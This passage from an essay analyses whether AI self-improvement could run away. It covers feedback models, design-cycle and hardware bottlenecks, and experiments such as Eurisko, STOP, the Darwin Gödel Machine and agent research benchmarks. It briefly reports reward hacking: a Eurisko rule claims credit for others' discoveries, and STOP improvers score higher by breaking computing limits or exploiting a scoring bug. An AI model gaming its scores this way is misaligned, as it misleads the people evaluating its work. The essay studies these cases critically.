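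Now suppose a different AI is worse than most people at law, teaching and running a business, but good at finding small improvements to training methods. Its gain is only 3, but automatic tests confirm its results and nine tenths of them reach the next model. At the same hardening rate, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.9 / 2 = 1.35, so this loop has tipped. Cunningham and colleagues cover this kind of case by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most work needs. In their model, the narrow abilities alone can sustain the acceleration, while the broad ones may lag behind or catch up later.

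A loop like this weakens Walsh's argument that the tipping point cannot lie below human level. The second AI's speed, numbers and machine-checkable results could raise a and X without making it more intelligent than its designers. Whether that increase is large enough also depends on S, which is a property of the remaining problems, not of the designer.

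## Whether slow design cycles would hold the AI back

According to premise 4 of the argument that Walsh criticises, slow reproduction and evolution will not hold back an intelligence that people design. Taken literally, this is almost certainly true. The human brain took two million years to grow to its present size, or some 80,000 generations of about 25 years each, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model much like any other file. But to get a better model, the company has to run experiments, obtain chips and train a successor, and these steps may be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with biology.

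### Three clocks

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge compared how fast natural selection, human thought and machine simulation solve problems. Natural selection tests a change on living animals over many generations. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as radical a departure from the human past as humans are from other animals. He expected these machines to create still more intelligent ones in even less time.

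However, engineering is slower than thought. An engineer may think of a new chip in an afternoon but need years to find out whether a factory can make it. Thinking can replace a test only if the designer already knows enough to predict the result. An AI is software, so it isn't limited by the pace of biology, but it is still limited by the pace of the laboratories and factories it depends on, unless it can speed them up.

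### Doublings that come ever sooner

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of how machines learn from examples, described how it might do so. In the 1980s, the computing power that a dollar bought doubled about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the pace of this improvement depends on the number of computer scientists, and that people spend a fixed sum each year on machines that do the same work. Let c be the size of the whole community, people and machines together, x the computing power per dollar, and m the yearly spending. Both c and x start at 1. Then

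dc/dt = m × x and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

The number 0.173 is ln(2)/4, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Cheaper computing adds researchers faster, and more researchers make computing cheaper faster. Together the two equations give

dc/dt = m + 0.087 × (c² − 1)

Once the machines greatly outnumber the people, each doubling of the community quadruples its rate of growth, so its size becomes infinite at a definite date. If one year's spending, at starting prices, buys machines equal to the entire human community, that date is 4.6 years away. With a tenth of the spending it is 11.1 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.5 years away, which is less than five times as long as with full spending.

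Solomonoff did not expect a real infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and guessed that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He singled out the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Its price had kept falling only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he admitted that only faith led him to expect undiscovered technologies to continue the trend.

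Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in 1996, in which the researchers become faster instead of more numerous. Chalmers, who quotes it, uses the term "speed explosion" for the result. Computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' work. Once the researchers are AIs running on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. All the doublings together take

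2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the computers are 1,024 times as fast, and all the remaining doublings take about a day and a half in total. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent but work well together. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the four years.

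In a November 1996 email, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Robin Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. He also wrote that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them.

Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. In his 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he explained how much a speed explosion would require. He first imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier or ten years later. He guessed that the time they needed to double the number of transistors on a chip would go from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines. Yudkowsky replied that a large cluster of them would probably be enough,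 but that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers run on the chips they make. If someone gave them chips six doublings ahead, all their work would go 64 times as fast. But this holds only if the investors and customers run on the same chips, and if robots give everyone hands and eyes that speed up at the same rate. He did not think the scenario "the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it only to show what strong feedback looks like.

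Without the fast hands and eyes, the series no longer adds up to four years. Suppose that thinking takes one year of the first two-year doubling, building and testing take the other, and only the thinking gets faster. The doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 years and so on. They approach one year each, so progress never becomes more than twice as fast as it was at the start.

### The fast-thinking dog

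Walsh objects to an earlier step in the speed argument. Adapting an idea from Vinge, he says that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and he finds it "not at all clear" that a higher clock speed could replace them.

In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked a mailing list whether a sped-up human brain or a sped-up dog brain would be a superintelligence. The dog example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that enough speed makes any mind intelligent. Bostrom noted that any person of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine with enough scrap paper, but that takes only rule-following, not insight. Hal Finney, quoted by Hara Ra (1997) in *Re: Genius dogs*, had argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity, however long or hard they thought.

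But the dog example challenges premise 3 more than premise 4. It shows that speed does not help a mind that cannot design AI at all. A mind that can make some progress will make it sooner if it thinks faster, and AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. Walsh also leaves out Vinge's caveat that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before running it at high speed. Recursive self-improvement involves this kind of rewiring, done by the fast minds themselves.

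### Hall's reasons for a slow takeoff

Hall had more practical reasons to expect a slow takeoff. In 2007 he estimated that only the ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and their owners needed them for other work. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. People take years to grow up and about another decade to become expert at anything, including AI programming. A scientific community then needs time to develop a theory, and engineers need more time to put it into practice. Even with a complete theory of the mind, writing the software would take years, and the early versions would be incomplete and buggy.

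Contrary to Hall's forecast about jobs, AI became a capable programmer before it became a dependable truck driver or secretary. The length of human education is also a weak reason to expect delay. Solomonoff had noted that training a very intelligent machine is expensive, but training the next one is cheap because people can transfer the first machine's memory to it. Hall's own hypothetical machine, which runs a thousand times as fast as a person, could complete a decade of study in less than four days.

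The time that a research community needs is harder to dismiss. Fast copies of an AI could do the thinking, writing and arguing much more quickly, but reading results faster does not make an experiment finish sooner. Hall's strongest point is therefore about the time experiments take. How much this matters depends on whether experiments take less time as AI improves.

### Ord's analysis of generation time

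In August 2026, Ord examined this question using generation time, the time from one improved AI to the next one it helped to make. Mathematical models of self-improvement usually treat progress as continuous, so that a slightly better AI immediately does slightly better research, but real feedback loops move in steps. Ord compares them to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound has to travel back to the microphone. Listeners often don't notice such short steps, so a continuous model works well enough. In AI development, the steps can last months or years.

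In a model with steps, capability after the next round is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where f(Aₙ) is the improvement that an AI of capability Aₙ makes. Each improvement is finite, so capability is still finite after any number of rounds, however steeply f rises. If every round takes at least a day, for example, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Capability can become infinite by that date only if infinitely many rounds fit in, and that requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

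The time each round takes also has to shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Suppose the first round takes two years and the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year, 1/2 a year and so on, and their total grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1/2 a year, 2/9, 1/8 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with finding that a quadratic speed-up is enough and a linear one is not.

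Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the improvements add up to more than any finite number, so capability has no ceiling.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which just fails the Zeno condition, and each round multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2,048 after 22 months and has 620 digits three months later, yet it never becomes infinite. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to capability. Capability in this loop does become infinite, but only after about 100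 years, and it gains only about 69 units in the first 50.

The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an explosion would be. It does explain why growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a particular date, as is normal in a model with steps. If capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in the first year but still be finite at every later date.

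### What happens when the cycle stops shrinking

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum, growth speeds up until generation times reach it, then continues at a steady rate. For example, if computing speed doubled as in Yudkowsky's series but no doubling could take less than three months, it would eventually double every three months.

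| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 |
| 5th | 3 months | 4 years | 32 |
| 8th | 3 months | 4.75 years | 256 |
| 12th | 3 months | 5.75 years | 4,096 |

The first four doublings take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles four times a year, which is a sixteenfold increase annually. At the four-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in the original series, the computers are only 32 times as fast as at the start. Later growth depends heavily on the floor. Speed would only double each year with a floor of one year, but would grow about 4,000-fold a year with a floor of one month.

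Ord divides an explosion of this kind into four phases, numbered from 0:

- **Phase 0:** people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate itself rises.
- **Phase 2:** the generation time has reached its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
- **Phase 3:** capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

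In the example, phase 1 lasts 3.75 years. Phase 2 is exponential only if each round improves the AI by a fixed percentage. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, capability rises in a straight line. The ceiling in phase 3 could come well before the highest intelligence possible, for instance because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

### Burtsev's delay limit

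Burtsev derives a related limit from the reproduction number, R. If a laboratory's small lead over its expected path comes back R times as large after a delay T, the lead can grow by at most a factor of R in each period of length T. That is a growth rate of ln(R)/T. With R = 2 and a delay of half a year, the highest possible rate is

ln(2) / 0.5 ≈ 1.39 per year

which means a doubling every six months. A laboratory that could do research 1 percent more cheaply than on its original path would be about 2 percent ahead after half a year and 4 percent ahead after a year. The limit applies only to such leads, not to capability as a whole.

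More researchers and computers bring the laboratory closer to the limit but not past it. Suppose R is 2, the delay is half a year, and a lead would last a year on average without feedback. In Burtsev's model, the lead doubles every 1.3 years. Making all the laboratory's research ten times as fast without shortening the delay reduces this to 0.59 years, and making it a hundred times as fast reduces it only to 0.51 years. A laboratory that has already greatly sped up its research would therefore gain more by halving the delay than by doubling its staff.

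Burtsev assumed the delay rather than measuring it. He used half a year in most of his scenarios, 0.3 years for secretive laboratories with fast internal cycles, and a full year for rival blocs that copy one another's advances slowly. Whether these values are reasonable depends on how long the separate steps take.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The slowest design cycle is in chip manufacturing. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Ord estimates that designing a successor to this technology will take decades. Chips improve in other ways in the meantime. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys rises 35% a year, doubling about every 2.3 years.

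Companies can also buy more chips without waiting for better ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Burtsev warns that power supplies, cooling and data centres grow only as fast as people can build them. In one illustration, he assumes that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase in computing power, and that the supply grows by about 28 percent a year. On those assumptions, the increase would take 18 years. At the recent growth rate of chip sales, it would take five.

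More intelligence could speed up chip design, because much of that work is reasoning and simulation. It could also help engineers find the causes of manufacturing defects sooner. It would do less to speed up the construction of a factory or the connection of a power station, at least until AI could direct large numbers of capable robots. Yudkowsky's scenario required robots like these, which could do physical work quickly.

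### Pretraining

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, takes weeks or months. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a language model with openly published training details, reports that pretraining the version with 32 billion adjustable numbers took about 47 days, using 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips at first and then 1,024. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

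Epoch AI also calculates that a run of more than about nine months is not worthwhile, and expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. A developer who wants the best model by a certain date can start now or wait for better methods and chips. Waiting leaves less time for training, but makes each day of training more productive. If this productivity grows at a continuous rate g, the best length for a run is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective, so

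1/g = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

By this calculation, more intelligent AI could shorten pretraining indirectly, by improving algorithms faster. If AI researchers made algorithms 30 times as efficient each year instead of 3 times, the same formula would put the longest worthwhile run at 3.2 months, because a run that started later with better methods would overtake a longer one. AI could also shorten a run directly by finding methods that need less computation for the same result. But developers may use the saved computation to train a larger model for just as long. The growth in training times since 2020 suggests they have often done so.

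This effect also could not produce a mathematical singularity by itself, because the best length of a training run falls to zero only if the rate of improvement has already become infinite. Ord expects the time to train a new generation of models to stop falling at some limit above zero.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and makes successful behaviour more likely. This takes hours to weeks. All the training of *Olmo 3* after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, took about nine days. Its developers then continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to produce version 3.1.

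Most of this time goes into generating the model's attempts rather than adjusting the model afterwards. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an analysis of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, finds that generating attempts takes most of the time and energy. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that for two smaller models, an early stage took 2.7 hours and 4 hours, with about 11 seconds spent scoring answers in each run. A later stage with longer reasoning took 76 hours for the larger of the two, and generation took up 87 percent of the time in a typical step. A few very long answers caused much of the delay, because the rest of the system had to wait for them to finish.

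A more intelligent AI could shorten this stage by reasoning more briefly, or by choosing the tasks a model learns most from. But the stage could also become slower as developers train AI on longer projects. The larger CantoneseLLM model went through 300 training steps in the later stage, one after another. If each step included a task that took a full day, 300 steps would take most of a year. Using more chips would allow more attempts at once, but it wouldn't make any single attempt finish sooner.

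Besides these runs, developers have to test ideas in smaller experiments before using them in a large model. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a study of how to build safety into small language models, took roughly 15 days on a single workstation with four graphics chips. A large company could run many such experiments at once, and a better researcher could save time by choosing fewer, more informative ones. But an experiment that depends on the result of another still has to wait for it.

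### Changes to an agent's software

The fastest loop changes only the software around the model, such as its instructions, its tools and the way it stores notes. Ord estimates that one round can take seconds. More intelligence helps this loop most, because the work is almost entirely writing text and code, and an AI can test many changes at once. But Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own software might improve somewhat but is very unlikely to take off.

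Fast loops of this kind run inside slower ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that software changes can make any given model at most 50 percent more capable, and that a new model with the same room for such changes arrives every six months. The changes then multiply capability by at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year, whether the agent finds them in a week or a minute. Once AI has made the fast steps very fast, the steps it has not shortened take up most of the remaining time. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

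Slow steps can limit an explosion and still leave people very little time. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Shortening a two-year design cycle to about ten weeks would be enough for that, provided that each cycle still brought the same improvement, so the generation time would not have to approach zero.

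## What AI systems have done so far to improve AI

Programs have worked on improving AI since the early 1980s, and by 2026 they were doing much of the research work at leading companies. In each case, people let some parts of the system change and kept others fixed, and the fixed parts limit how much the system can improve. A program might improve its answers to a task, the tools it works with, the model it runs on, or its own method of making improvements.

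### Eurisko and the missing knowledge

Lenat's Eurisko could change its own method of making improvements. His earlier program, AM, searched for mathematical concepts using rules of thumb that it could not change, and it eventually stopped making interesting discoveries. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown explained that AM had done well at first because it stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small random change to such a program often produces another mathematical concept. The rules of thumb were much longer, and a random change usually turned them into nonsense. To avoid this in Eurisko, Lenat split each rule into many small labelled parts, so that changing one part would produce a different rule that still made sense.

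Eurisko scored its rules by how much they contributed to valuable discoveries. One rule it wrote soon reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever another rule discovered something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He also put his own share of the credit for Eurisko's best-known success, the Traveller victory, at about 60 percent.

Lenat came to believe that Eurisko stalled because it knew too little about the world, and that more computer time or a better notation wouldn't have been enough. People often find new ideas by analogy with things they already know, and Eurisko knew hardly anything beyond what he had entered. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge for computers by hand. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky ignored this explanation. Language models now learn a lot of this knowledge from text, so experiments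 with them test whether Lenat was right.

### An improver that works on itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran an experiment of this kind. They started with a short program called an improver. Given a piece of code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to work on. Round t of the process is

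Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The improver I appears twice on the right because it is both the tool and the thing to improve. L is the language model, which never changes. The score û is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on a set of test tasks.

The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten binary digits, each labeled according to whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score over five runs rose during the first few rounds. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure made the improver worse on average. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3 percent.

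GPT-3.5 had started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65 percent against 61. Zelikman and colleagues think this was mainly because GPT-4 produced elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 often produced reasonable ideas but implemented them crudely. One of its strategies replaced bits of text at random, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's longer code. GPT-3.5 was therefore worse at improving the improver despite its better starting score, which supports Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving the ability to do it.

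The researchers next took an improver that had gone through four rounds with GPT-4 on the parity puzzle and tried it, without further changes, on five other tasks.

| Task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
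| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The gains on unrelated tasks show that GPT-4 had found better general ways to search for solutions. A common one was to keep a list of the best attempts and develop each further. This resembles a method that researchers published after the model's training data ended, so GPT-4 probably didn't just copy it. But Zelikman and colleagues do not think its improvers were better than those that experts write by hand. They also point out that an improver that does better on tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself, and the table measures only performance on tasks.

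The experiment had the same problem as Eurisko. A loop that selects whatever scores best also selects for mistakes in the score. When the researchers did not strictly enforce computing limits, programs that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the improver selected them. A flaw in the scoring code once produced an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent. People had to find and correct these mistakes.

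### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2025, the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI built a larger experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Fortune, 2025). It begins with a coding agent, which is a language model with instructions and tools for writing software. The agent attempts a set of programming problems, examines the logs of its attempts and proposes a change to its own code. The changed version then attempts the problems too. This test replaces a requirement of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, which was supposed to prove that a change to its code would help before making it.

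It also keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them, so a version with a mediocre score may still lead to a good one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs from public software projects, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. The developers held constant the language model, the test problems and the procedure for choosing which version to modify next.

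Rewriting its own code is a programming task, so the developers expected an agent that programs better to be better at improving itself. They tested this with a variant in which the original agent made all the changes, even after better agents were available. This variant produced weaker agents, which is small but direct evidence that a better improver can make better improvements. It does not show that the improvements get larger over time. With a fixed model they presumably run out, as Ord expects of agents that change only their own software.

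### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own model

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found a new way to multiply matrices, has also sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication used in that training. The operation ran 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

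Here an AI helped to train its own successor, but the effect was tiny. The two percentages imply that the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5 percent. The actual saving of 1 percent was worth less than a tenth of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion from software efficiency to index scores. Epoch AI finds that the best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, AlphaEvolve's saving was worth less than two days of progress.

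AlphaEvolve sped up the calculations used to train Gemini but did not change Gemini's learning method or training data, and people chose which calculation to speed up. A 1 percent saving in training time is worth a lot of money to a company that trains very large models, but runaway self-improvement would require far more savings like this, or much larger ones.

### Agents as researchers

By 2026, agents were running whole series of experiments. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released a program called autoresearch, which lets agents use graphics chips directly to pursue a goal such as lowering a model's error on test data. A person chooses the number to optimise, and the agent chooses and runs the experiments. According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, autoresearch popularised this way of working.

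Anthropic repeats a similar test with each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes certain checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result does not imply a 52-fold gain in real training. The comparison between models is more useful because both started from the same code, and it shows a large rise in the ability to carry out one part of AI research.

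A project from April 2026 gave agents more freedom in studying whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The project used a scale on which 0 percent is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100 percent is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. A group of agents running on Claude reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

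The agents designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings. But two people working full time for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People also picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. As Josephson's account of algorithmic progress would predict, the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Still, the agents invented ways to train a model, which is much closer to improving AI than speeding up a calculation is.

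### How much research work agents can finish

These are selected projects, and everyday research may be harder to automate. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday that people did. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote.

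A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers how often agents need no help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

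OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If they have learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate could rise without any improvement in the agents. If they now give agents harder tasks, the success rate understates the improvement. Between August and mid-October, success rates ranged from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. An average across all tasks can therefore hide a weak step that slows the rest.

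Anthropic reports a higher success rate, 76 percent on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. This figure is hard to compare with OpenAI's because Anthropic sorted tasks by how loosely engineers had specified them, while OpenAI sorted them by length. Anthropic also used a Claude model to judge whether each session had succeeded.

Self-improvement depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people can match a full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff had estimated a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues used that factor to calculate a reproduction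 number for AI research of a little under 0.6. With 1.7 instead, the result would be about 0.2.

The two surveys asked different questions about different models, so 0.2 is not a better estimate than 0.6. But asking people to consider a hypothetical trade-off may produce more careful answers than asking them directly about productivity, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than its staff estimated. The gap between the surveys shows that researchers' reports of their own speed are weak evidence.

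### Choosing the next experiment

An agent that can carry out any experiment still has to choose worthwhile ones. Researchers call this judgement "taste", and many regard it as the part of their work that will be hardest to automate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests taste separately from programming skill. The model or person being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes and runs the code.

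The test has eight new research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and adapting trained models. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison.

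Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing time it saves. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the experts. The test had only eight problems, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on seven of the problems, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts.

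The multiplier of the best available models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and about every 3 months after that. This looks like the acceleration an intelligence explosion would bring, but it depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each model's final result, regardless of how long it took, and found no acceleration. By that measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period.

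The two measures can diverge because a model can reach a known level sooner without going much beyond it. A model that matches the expert after 20 hours has another 20 hours left, but these may add little if the remaining improvements are hard to find. For a company whose research has to wait for experiments to finish, the first measure is a good guide to how much time it could save. The second is more relevant to whether AI will find things that people would have missed. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the chance that better taste alone would sustain a runaway rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call the substitution naive, and the slower trend would presumably change the result less.

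They also chose problems with quick, automatic scoring, which much of AI research lacks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement before any experiments are run, by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for agreement among the researchers themselves. This test has the opposite weakness to TasteVal. It treats human preferences as correct, so a model with better judgement than people would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

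Anthropic instead tested models on real research sessions. It found 129 moments when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions were judged better in 51 percent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic had selected moments when people chose badly, it repeated the test on 127 moments when they had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Models are therefore becoming useful for catching researchers' mistakes, but they are still well short of choosing better than researchers in general.

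### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models now help to improve models. He argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that runaway self-improvement needs three further conditions. The models must be able to keep the improvement loop going, each generation must bring larger improvements than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three from being met, so he thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

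Part of the friction is that agents do well when they have a single number to raise or lower, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert writes that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at anything else. He recalls that during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were excited about "AutoML", which was supposed to find new model designs automatically, but that it never changed his job.

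He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four of them, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. People will continue to decide who gets computing power, and no company is likely to let agents use billions of dollars' worth of it entirely on their own.

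In response to this kind of argument, Anthropic says that great insights are rare in AI, and that years pass between ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the work agents do best. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could set directions, which is a small share of the work, and leave the rest to Claude.

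This reply supports a large but limited speed-up. If setting directions is 5 percent of the work and agents do everything else instantly, research goes only 20 times as fast. Anthropic has already met a limit of this kind, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. So Anthropic could be right that progress will become very fast even if Lambert is right that it won't run away.

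Lambert's point about running out of tasks is weaker than his others because it assumes that people have to think of the tasks, and the agents in the supervision project proposed their own. His point about narrowness is harder to answer, since every success described so far, including the supervision project, depended on a score that people had defined in advance.

It is also unclear what he means by linear progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen linearly since September 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 14-point gain corresponds to software nearly nine times as efficient. Linear growth on the index can therefore mean exponential growth in efficiency. In an intelligence explosion, the best score would have to rise at an increasing rate.

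In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a different objection, comparing forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI. For the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time, he finds that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He argues that real work is far messier than benchmarks, and also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

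That is a strong reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as if they were research. It is weaker evidence about whether AI's contribution is growing, because an agent can fall far short of a forecast and still help more each month. The slow growth from June to October would be evidence against acceleration, but OpenAI's warning applies here too, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

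### Which of Walsh's observations still hold

In 2016, Walsh observed that people had worked out every improvement to deep learning's algorithms, but AI systems have since made some too. AlphaEvolve improved the training of the model it runs on, and Anthropic's agents designed training methods of their own. Walsh also doubted that a system that understands text could help improve these algorithms, but companies now use language models every day to develop their successors.

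On a strict reading, part of his doubt still holds. AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training faster without changing how Gemini learns, and the methods from the supervision project did not work cleanly at full size. Agents have clearly contributed to better training, but no agent in these cases found a fundamentally better learning algorithm for the models it runs on.

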